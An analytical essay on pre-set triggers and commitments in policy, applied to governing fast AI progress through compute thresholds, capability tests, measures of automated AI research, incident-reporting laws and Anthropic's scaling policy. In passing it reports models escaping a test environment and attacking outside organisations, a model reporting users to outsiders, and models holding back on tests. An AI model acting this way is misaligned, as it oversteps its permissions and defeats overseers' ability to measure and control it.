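Choosing a trigger also involves a trade-off between how clear the event is and how early it comes. In 2012 President Obama's declared limit was an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Prime Minister Netanyahu of Israel wanted to stop Iran from gaining the capability to make one. A finished weapon is a clearer event than a capability, at least if inspectors can find it, but it leaves little time for prevention. Capability comes earlier, but experts can argue for years about whether a country has it. A government could avoid choosing a single point by setting several triggers in sequence, with the mildest response attached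 to the earliest and least certain sign.

The prepared response may also be wrong for the event. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, the economist Schelling doubted that governments could plan for everything, because there are "too many contingencies and not enough hours in the day". His example was China's attack on India in October 1962. Anyone asked beforehand what the United States would do if China set out to destroy the Indian army could only have guessed what the president would decide.

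However, a response can be worth automating even if it doesn't work in every real danger. Suppose it works in only half of them and is wasted, at a cost of C, in the other half. With L at 20 times C, the average saving in a real danger falls to 9.5C and the threshold rises to about 10%, still below the 15% that an alarm implies. If it works in only a quarter of them, the threshold reaches 19%, and the government should leave the decision to a person. Responses that are useful in many emergencies, such as recalling staff or collecting more information, are therefore safer to automate than one designed for a single scenario.

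### Why a government might want to bind itself

So far the argument for a trigger has been speed. A different argument applies when people will change their behaviour according to what they expect the government to do.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a fixed rule can beat free choice even when officials know exactly how their policies work and agree on what they want. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains that until then, free choice seemed at least as good as any rule, because an official who liked what the rule prescribed could choose it anyway.

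One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best choice will be to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build. Suppose the houses are worth 4 to their owners, flooding would do 15 of damage, and the levees cost 10. Once the houses are up, it makes sense to spend 10 to prevent 15 of damage. But the owners gain 4 while taxpayers spend 10, so the country is worse off by 6. If the owners had believed that the government would not build levees, they would not have built there.

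Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem arises even when each government takes the whole future into account, because it cannot change what people expected before it chose. The government therefore needs a law against building on the flood plain, or some other way to stop a later government from doing what will then look best. Their patent example works the same way. Once somebody has invented a drug, letting everyone copy it would be efficient, but if inventors expected that, they would invent fewer drugs.

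This argument does not apply to natural hazards. A city's promise to evacuate has no effect on a hurricane's path, so speed is the only reason to set the trigger in advance. A trigger aimed at a company or a rival state can also influence what the target does, so it may be worth having even if officials could decide just as quickly on the day.

Schelling applied similar reasoning to war. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees it burn has to plan for a fight. The small Western garrison in Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers could have died in an attack, and the United States could hardly have ignored their deaths. The aim in both cases is to leave the other side with the last chance to avoid a disaster.

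*The Art of Commitment* also describes two standing orders that came close to automatic triggers. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise if the country came under armed attack, with or without a government order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. In April 1940 the Swiss army similarly instructed every soldier to treat any announcement of surrender as enemy propaganda. Schelling thought both were meant mainly for discipline and morale but might also have helped to deter an invader.

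A threat such as "One more step and I shoot" works only if people believe that stopping will save them. The original Glenn Amendment penalties had no end date, so they offered no such assurance. Schelling also distinguishes between deterring someone from starting something and compelling them to stop or reverse it. The side making a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely for the other to move, but to compel, it must set a deadline and state clearly how far the other side has to go.

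*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying for something expensive, such as a troop deployment, before any challenge comes. Fearon's earlier article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), argues that backing down does leaders more political damage as a public confrontation continues. Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands when they can, even though this locks them in and makes war more likely.

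### Will the commitment hold?

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states hardly ever take this advice because leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war more than they fear being doubted. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 has wording that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. States also refuse to let computers start wars, and even the Soviet Perimeter system left the launch to people. To show they are serious, leaders usually sink costs instead, because that leaves them free to change their minds.

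Obama's warning to Syria fits this description. In 2012 he called the use of chemical weapons a red line. When Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with nerve gas the following August, he asked Congress to approve a strike, then dropped the idea after Russia offered to help remove Syria's declared stocks. Gould-Davies, a former British diplomat, cites the case as evidence that red lines are seldom fixed, since what a state will accept can change quickly. Breaking his public promise did Obama some political damage, but he evidently expected a war to be worse.

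Reiter's evidence is persuasive about war, although the Norwegian order seems to be a partial exception, perhaps because it would have applied only after an invasion, when Norway could no longer stay out. Reiter also accepts that the balance may be different for constitutions or criminal sentencing, where a rigid rule does less damage if it is wrong. By the same reasoning, governments should find it easier to keep a promise to inspect a site or suspend a licence than a promise to carry out a bombing. This is another argument for attaching triggers to modest responses, though these may also deter less.

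The threshold formula also leaves out alarm fatigue, because it treats each alarm separately and assumes that people will obey it. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add the chance that people will obey a warning. In the detector example, the public would get five or six false alarms for each real one. If that halved the number of people who obeyed, it would also halve the benefit of responding. A trigger that is worthwhile by the formula may therefore need a higher threshold to keep people obeying it.

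### Stopping just short of the line

When a threshold is public, a rival knows exactly what it must not do. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, argued that clear limits on Iran's nuclear programme would help diplomacy and prevent a conflict, and would not lead automatically to war. But with a clear limit, the rival also learns how far it can safely go.

Schelling compares this to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands, then wades, and soon the parents are shouting not to swim out of sight. This is usually called salami tactics, a name that *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader who said in the late 1940s that he had sliced away his rivals' parties a piece at a time. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* finds the same behaviour in the Berlin blockade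 and the Cuban missile crisis, where each side looked for grey areas in the other's limits and took what it could without opening fire. RAND, an American research organisation, describes more recent cases of Russia, China and Iran using measures short of war to stretch American thresholds.

Altman and Miller examine the limits that states have set on other countries' nuclear programmes, and how a determined government can get around each one. A ban on testing, for instance, leaves a country free to build untested bombs. If the limit is assembling a weapon, the country can keep the parts in separate buildings.

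Iran's conduct after September 2012 shows both effects of a public line. That month at the United Nations, Netanyahu drew a red line on a picture of a bomb, at a point widely understood to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%. Over the next year Iran converted part of its stock into a form that was harder to enrich further, and the rest stayed below that amount. Meanwhile it installed thousands more centrifuges, which would have let it cross the line much faster. Iran may have had other reasons for the conversion, but the threat seems to have limited only the stockpile that Netanyahu's line covered.

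If a government sets a trigger well before the dangerous point, a rival who stops 99% of the way to the trigger has done roughly what the government wanted. A trigger set at the dangerous point leaves no such margin. But an earlier trigger causes more false alarms, and a rival can more easily believe that nobody would respond to so small a step.

A government can close some gaps in a trigger by measuring several things, or by counting a total over time so that small steps add up. It can also make clear that it must act when the line is reached but may also act below it. Schelling suggested being occasionally unreasonable, since a rival who has once met a "booby trap placed at random" will be more careful about loopholes. But unpredictable responses would also punish harmless mistakes and give up much of the clarity that made a fixed rule attractive.

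A rival might set off the trigger on purpose. In the invented gas example, a hostile neighbour could stop refilling the caverns for a week every autumn, blame a broken compressor, and make the listed factories cut their gas use each time. Ending the cuts after a short period unless officials decide to extend them would reduce the damage and let officials ask about the compressor while the factories were already saving gas.

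## Proposed triggers and responses for fast AI progress

In the hypothetical gas example, the danger stayed the same while the ministries argued, but AI models improve during a delay. If a government spends two months deciding what to do about one model, a better one may have replaced it by then.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(d/3.6) during a delay of d months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used an earlier METR estimate of the doubling time, about seven months, in its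 2026 report on automated AI R&D.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |

In November 2026 the best public models could complete tasks of up to about 27 hours. If the faster trend holds, that limit will reach about 40 hours after two months and 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year. The limit would grow about as much during a six-month government response at the faster rate as during a year-long response at the slower rate.

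### Longer tasks and greater danger

The harm a model can do depends on the task, who has access to the model, and whether defenders have one just as good, so a horizon ten times as long does not make a model ten times as dangerous. For example, an hour spent finding a flaw in a hospital's network might be more dangerous than thirty hours spent rewriting accounting software.

The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect very different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

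The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added some tasks that need judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models, and its staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. The newest models had still improved on this work from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

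A rule that took effect at a particular horizon would also depend on an uncertain measurement. METR put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That interval covers about 13 months of progress at the November doubling rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a threshold might take effect more than four months early or late.

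The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis. The time horizon is therefore more useful for working out how quickly a government needs to act than for deciding when to act.

### Training compute

The earliest candidate for a trigger is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators already presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. California's law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

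A developer knows how much compute it plans to use months before the model exists, and its cloud provider may be able to tell too. Outsiders might be able to infer some of this from electricity use. IFP suggests that simple power meters could help distinguish a data centre training a model from one running finished models, though a company might disguise its pattern of power use.

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. IFP estimates that training may become at least ten times as efficient every year. A model that needs 10^26 operations to train today might need only 10^25 next year, and a fixed compute limit would miss it while still catching large models that do nothing new. Measuring compute can also miss a change in how research is done. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR investigated a recent speed-up at Anthropic,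 a leading AI company, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

### Dangerous-capability tests

Testers can check for dangerous capabilities directly, for example by asking a model to break into a simulated network or solve problems in a virology laboratory. IFP's two example thresholds are an efficient attack on a major encryption system such as RSA and the design of an effective biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with commercial equipment.

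The developer sees the results first, usually after training and before release. That can be late, because staff may already be using the model for research. Governments see them early only if the company cooperates. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes American officials' dependence on voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave the government early access, but the latest documentation from Google and xAI did not mention sharing information with it. One developer's lawyers had reportedly advised against working with the government on tests for weapons risks because this might create liability.

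Companies that publish worrying results can also look worse than those that keep quiet. Anthropic attracted criticism for disclosing that one of its models sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders. According to CNAS, tests on competing models later found similar behaviour. If a bad result also triggered an expensive restriction, companies would have even less reason to look for bad results.

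A low score may mean that a model lacks the ability, that the testers did not find the right instructions, or that the model recognised the test and held back. A high score can also mislead, since an attack that works in a simulation may fail against a defended network. Even so, test results are much more closely related to the harm than compute is, so they are probably the better basis for restricting a particular model.

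### How much of the research AI does

For a government worried about automated AI R&D, the obvious thing to measure is how much of that work AI systems already do. The share can be misleading, however. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast as people. If the tasks have to be done one after another, research as a whole speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI works ten times as fast as people, automating half the work makes research 1.8 times as fast, automating 90% makes it 5.3 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 9.2 times as fast. The last human tasks matter most, and a company could report that AI writes nearly all its code while the work people still do delays everything else.

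Early evidence suggests that deciding what to investigate is one of those tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each attempt. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors judged that the agents made no substantial progress on the questions. IFP cites a more favourable result from Anthropic, whose models recorded a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, against 23% for two human researchers given similar time. The models could work towards a numerical score on that problem, which may explain much of the difference from Kirgis and colleagues' result.

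Companies can measure activity using their own records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI sorts its coding agents' work into six phases of research, starting with choosing directions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but researchers also had more computing power by then. An indicator like this can rise because a company has bought more chips.

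For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team tried to measure the speed-up itself by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica reports that, by the team's main estimate, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. If a law had set its trigger at twice the earlier pace, whoever chose the analysis would have decided whether the trigger took effect.

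People outside the companies have less evidence. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that work with harder-to-check results may have sped up less. As of August 2026, IFP could see no recent speed-up in Epoch's benchmarking. Part of the discrepancy comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the internal models make this hard to believe.

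Even investigators with access can't always publish the evidence that convinced them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's scaling policy.

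That disagreement matters because a speed-up in research is the closest of these triggers to the danger, and it also seems the hardest to confirm officially. At a 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers treated the use of AI in research as a sign of rapid acceleration to come, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The two groups could presumably look at the same data and still disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

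### Incidents

An actual accident is harder to dismiss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its unreleased models had worked together to escape an isolated test environment. The models took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

A trigger based on incidents acts only after something has gone wrong, and the company is usually the first to know unless a victim notices. A company that watches its models closely will also find more incidents than one that does not, so a rule based on the number of reports could punish the more careful company. A threshold based on harm avoids some of this, but it would ignore a model's escape if somebody happened to stop it before it did any damage.

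### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky argued for linking these triggers to responses. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to apply stated safeguards or limits if an AI model reaches a stated capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deploying the model or, if necessary, stops developing it. One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Before deploying it, the developer would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help. Companies had begun adopting such policies in 2023, but the essay's version of the idea is the best known.

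Triggers are attractive because people can agree on them without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who expects automated research within two years and someone who expects it in thirty can both accept a rule for what happens if it arrives, because the sceptic expects never to be affected by it. This works best when the threshold is far away, because once a model is close, the company that built it knows roughly what it will lose under the rule.

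An if-then commitment has the form of an automatic trigger, but the company that makes the commitment has usually also run the tests and decided whether the condition was met. Karnofsky hoped that voluntary commitments would develop into regulation with outside checks.

### Five designs for governments

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. IFP thought "pace" could mean almost anything and proposed pacing only under specified conditions. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research, strengthening society's defences, or making existing AI more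 widely available. Under this proposal, AI might still improve faster than it does now.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would write the guidelines. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, staff inside the companies and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, which would make it a kind of watch centre. IFP proposes the guidelines as a prepared option. Crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving the resources, and IFP explicitly does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines.

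CNAS focuses more on the government's own readiness. It recommends regular exercises with companies, a review after every serious incident, and contingency plans to help officials act faster in AI scenarios. It also wants the White House science office to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation proves inadequate. Officials would then have a proposal ready, though Congress might still need months to pass it.

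RAND's 2025 work on loss of control, an emergency in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, proposes protocols for how to detect such an incident, whom to alert and how to contain it. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, favours red lines that governments agree on before a crisis.

China already has a general emergency system to build on. Its emergency law covers four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. For many kinds of disaster, officials also issue warnings on a four-colour scale from blue to red. In February 2025 the government included AI risks in its national emergency plan. Local officials know this system well from floods and epidemics, but they have no equivalent of a river gauge for an AI that improves inside a company's data centre.

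| Design | What it settles beforehand | What it leaves for the day |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's conditional pacing | Thresholds, and a plan for moving researchers and computing power | Whether to carry out the plan |
| CNAS's contingency planning | Scenarios, roles and draft policies | Which event justifies using them |
| RAND's loss-of-control protocols | How to detect, report and contain an incident | Whether people have really lost control, and how much damage to accept in containing it |
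| Chatham House's red lines | What governments will not accept | Who decides that someone has crossed a line, and how to respond |
| China's four phases | The order of work and a chain of command | How to recognise an AI emergency early |

None of the five proposals is fully automatic. IFP's design is the most complete for preparing a government to act quickly, because it links a threshold to a worked-out response. But IFP has not chosen the thresholds and gives only illustrative examples. CNAS's and RAND's proposals would be easier to adopt now, because officials can rehearse an emergency without agreeing on how likely it is.

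### What the law already fixes

Legislators have so far been most willing to fix the deadline for reporting an incident.

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
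| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| Proposed federal FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The European code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI accepted only one chapter. California's law came into force at the start of 2026, and New York's was written to take effect a year later.

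These deadlines are short compared with the pace of progress. At METR's rate, horizons grow by about 10% in 15 days and 2% in 72 hours. A bigger weakness is that the deadlines start running only when a company learns of an event that fits the definition. IFP found that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the escape in July. A federal bill introduced in June, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer to covering automated AI R&D. It would require developers to report internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially accelerate AI research.

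A report also doesn't trigger any particular response, so a California official who receives one has no list of measures that must follow within hours.

The European Union has gone further in giving officials authority. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, require developers to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, but the Commission decides whether to use its powers. Its authority over the market is also less useful against a model that a company in California uses only for its own research.

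The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, leaves much less discretion. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and any system with at least one listed "precursor" trait, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that it would criminalise AI that people already use.

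If that reading is right, the precursor list would not work as a warning, because the condition would be met on the day the law took effect. A precursor sign is normally a reason to investigate further or take a small step, but under the bill it would trigger the strongest response available. Supporters can reply that later signs may leave no time to act, and that a ban is easier to understand than a set of graduated thresholds. That month Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The narrower ban would fit the danger better, but courts would still have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from the everyday help that programmers get from AI.

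### Ranking the responses

The triggers discussed so far differ in how uncertain they are, so the responses attached to them should differ too. The table lists responses roughly from mildest to most severe. The entries are judgements, and the times apply only if officials already have the legal authority to act.

| Response | Time to take effect | Harm if the alarm is false | Can officials undo it? |
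|---|---|---|---|
| Demand data and call in experts | Hours to days | Staff time | Yes |
| Send government testers into the company | Days to weeks | Some delay, and a risk of leaks | Yes, apart from the leaks |
| Limit who may use a model inside the company | Days | Slower research | Yes |
| Hold back a release | At once | Lost sales and lost benefits to users | Mostly |
| Move researchers and chips to safety work | Weeks to months | Slower progress, perhaps a lost lead | Partly |
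| Withdraw a model from the market | Hours to days | Customers lose a tool they rely on | Yes |
| Stop a training run or all automated research | Hours | Large, especially if rivals continue | Work can restart, but the time is gone |
| Ban a class of systems by law | Months to years | Largest | Only with another law |

Officials can use the threshold formula to estimate how sure they need to be before acting. If demanding data does a hundredth as much harm as the good it would do in a real danger, it is worth doing at a 1% chance of danger. A pause that does half as much harm as good needs a 33% chance. An early and ambiguous sign, such as a large training run or a disputed estimate of research speed, could therefore trigger the first response or two automatically, but stopping the research would require other supporting evidence.

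A stricter rule makes sense for release. A company can take down a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, are free to download. Any check on such a release needs to happen beforehand.

Some of the most useful responses are missing from the table because they take too long to leave until a trigger is met. CNAS points out that many of them are outside AI, such as protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks or preparing for epidemics. IFP favours measures like these because they would be worthwhile even if automated research never became dangerous, so a government doesn't need a trigger to start them.

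### Arbitrary thresholds and their misuse

Critics of early thresholds can point to the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. CNAS argues that such a pause, based on speculative concerns, would have deprived the United States of transformative breakthroughs, though a six-month pause might only have delayed them. Still, a threshold set at GPT-4's level would look absurd now, because GPT-4 was simply the best model of the day and nobody had evidence that the next one would be dangerous.

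Companies and officials can also misuse thresholds. A large company might support a limit that its competitors will reach first, or officials might set one just low enough to cover a model from a company they dislike. IFP lists the risk of misuse among its five tests for any policy, and warns against concentrating power in a few companies. But governments can also act arbitrarily without thresholds, as in June 2026, when the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If a threshold is public, outsiders can at least check whether officials apply it to everyone. IFP adds that a government with no plan may respond to a scare with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

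Regularly revising an arbitrary threshold would make it less harmful. The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new act of parliament, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year. Annual review is normal for a regulator, but at the current rate reported by METR, the time horizon would grow tenfold between reviews.

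## How AI companies and governments have acted on warnings

Anthropic revises its thresholds much more often than once a year. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. OpenAI and Google adopted similar frameworks, but Anthropic's history is especially useful because the company kept one important promise and withdrew another.

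### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which matched levels of capability with the safeguards a model would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic restated this commitment at the start of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

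Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models that capable would be like. It promised a drastic response for the most dangerous models but did not say exactly what would trigger it.

Even the detailed parts were hard to follow exactly. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. Staff finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and did not design the tests in one area to show the safety margin the policy required. The company judged the risk from these lapses minimal. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin, which it said nobody could yet estimate with confidence. Both changes were defensible, but they also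 show how easily a company can loosen its own rules.

### The safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and used its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The threshold for these safeguards concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It added programs called classifiers to screen what users ask and what the model writes, and it made the model's weights harder to steal.

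No part of Anthropic's response was especially slow. The company had published an outline of the safeguards seven months earlier, so it had a prepared option and the means to use it. The policy probably helped by making staff treat the safeguards as a condition of release.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but a company that changes a requirement just before having to meet it will have trouble convincing outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

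### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause whenever the company's own safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

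Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement the same day, saying that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

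Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but this mostly had not happened. Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The company cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Under METR's November trend, if two companies started level and one stopped for six months while the other continued, its best model would have a time horizon about a third as long as its rival's.

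Critics can answer much of this from Anthropic's own documents. The company conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A footnote in earlier versions also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent protections, so the company could have kept the promise until it needed that exception. Ambiguous test results are also a reason for caution, and Anthropic treated them that way in 2025.

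Other critics doubt that Anthropic is willing to slow down at all. After reading the company's October 2026 filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it would not pace AI development on its own and that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that by the next month more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement on the severe risks of Anthropic's work. The Center for AI Safety, which led the statement, publishes their newsletter.

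Anthropic argues persuasively that a long pause by one company might achieve little, but it explains less persuasively why it had to withdraw the promise before a rival had forced the choice. If-then commitments usually become more tempting to rewrite as the threshold gets closer, which fits the critics' reading.

### What Anthropic still promises

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve.

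The promises to delay a model now depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections match theirs |
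| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race against a competitor whose safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations outside the table, but it has not promised to pause in this one, where a promise would matter most.

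A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D. Anthropic can find that this has happened if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also do so if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the speedup.

"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so the threshold is 81-fold in one year, rather than the 18-fold that comes from doubling nine.

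### Four months to recognise a threshold

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares a series of filings for Anthropic's share sale in which the company's position then changed. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it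 announced that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

If METR's suspicion was right, the official finding came 118 days late, long enough for time horizons to double at the November rate. Anthropic had the data and employed people who understood it, but reaching the finding was slow because the measure was hard to define. The company had revised the definition as recently as 8 July and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

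Letting the company act on its forecasts was a sensible way to gain time, since benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, with milder responses. Such a threshold could have triggered extra monitoring in the summer, while the researchers were debating whether 1.97 was close enough to two.

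### The pause that no rule required

On 30 November, nine months after withdrawing the promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest frontier model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the model's release and limits on employees' use of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that the company had pushed back training. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). The company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

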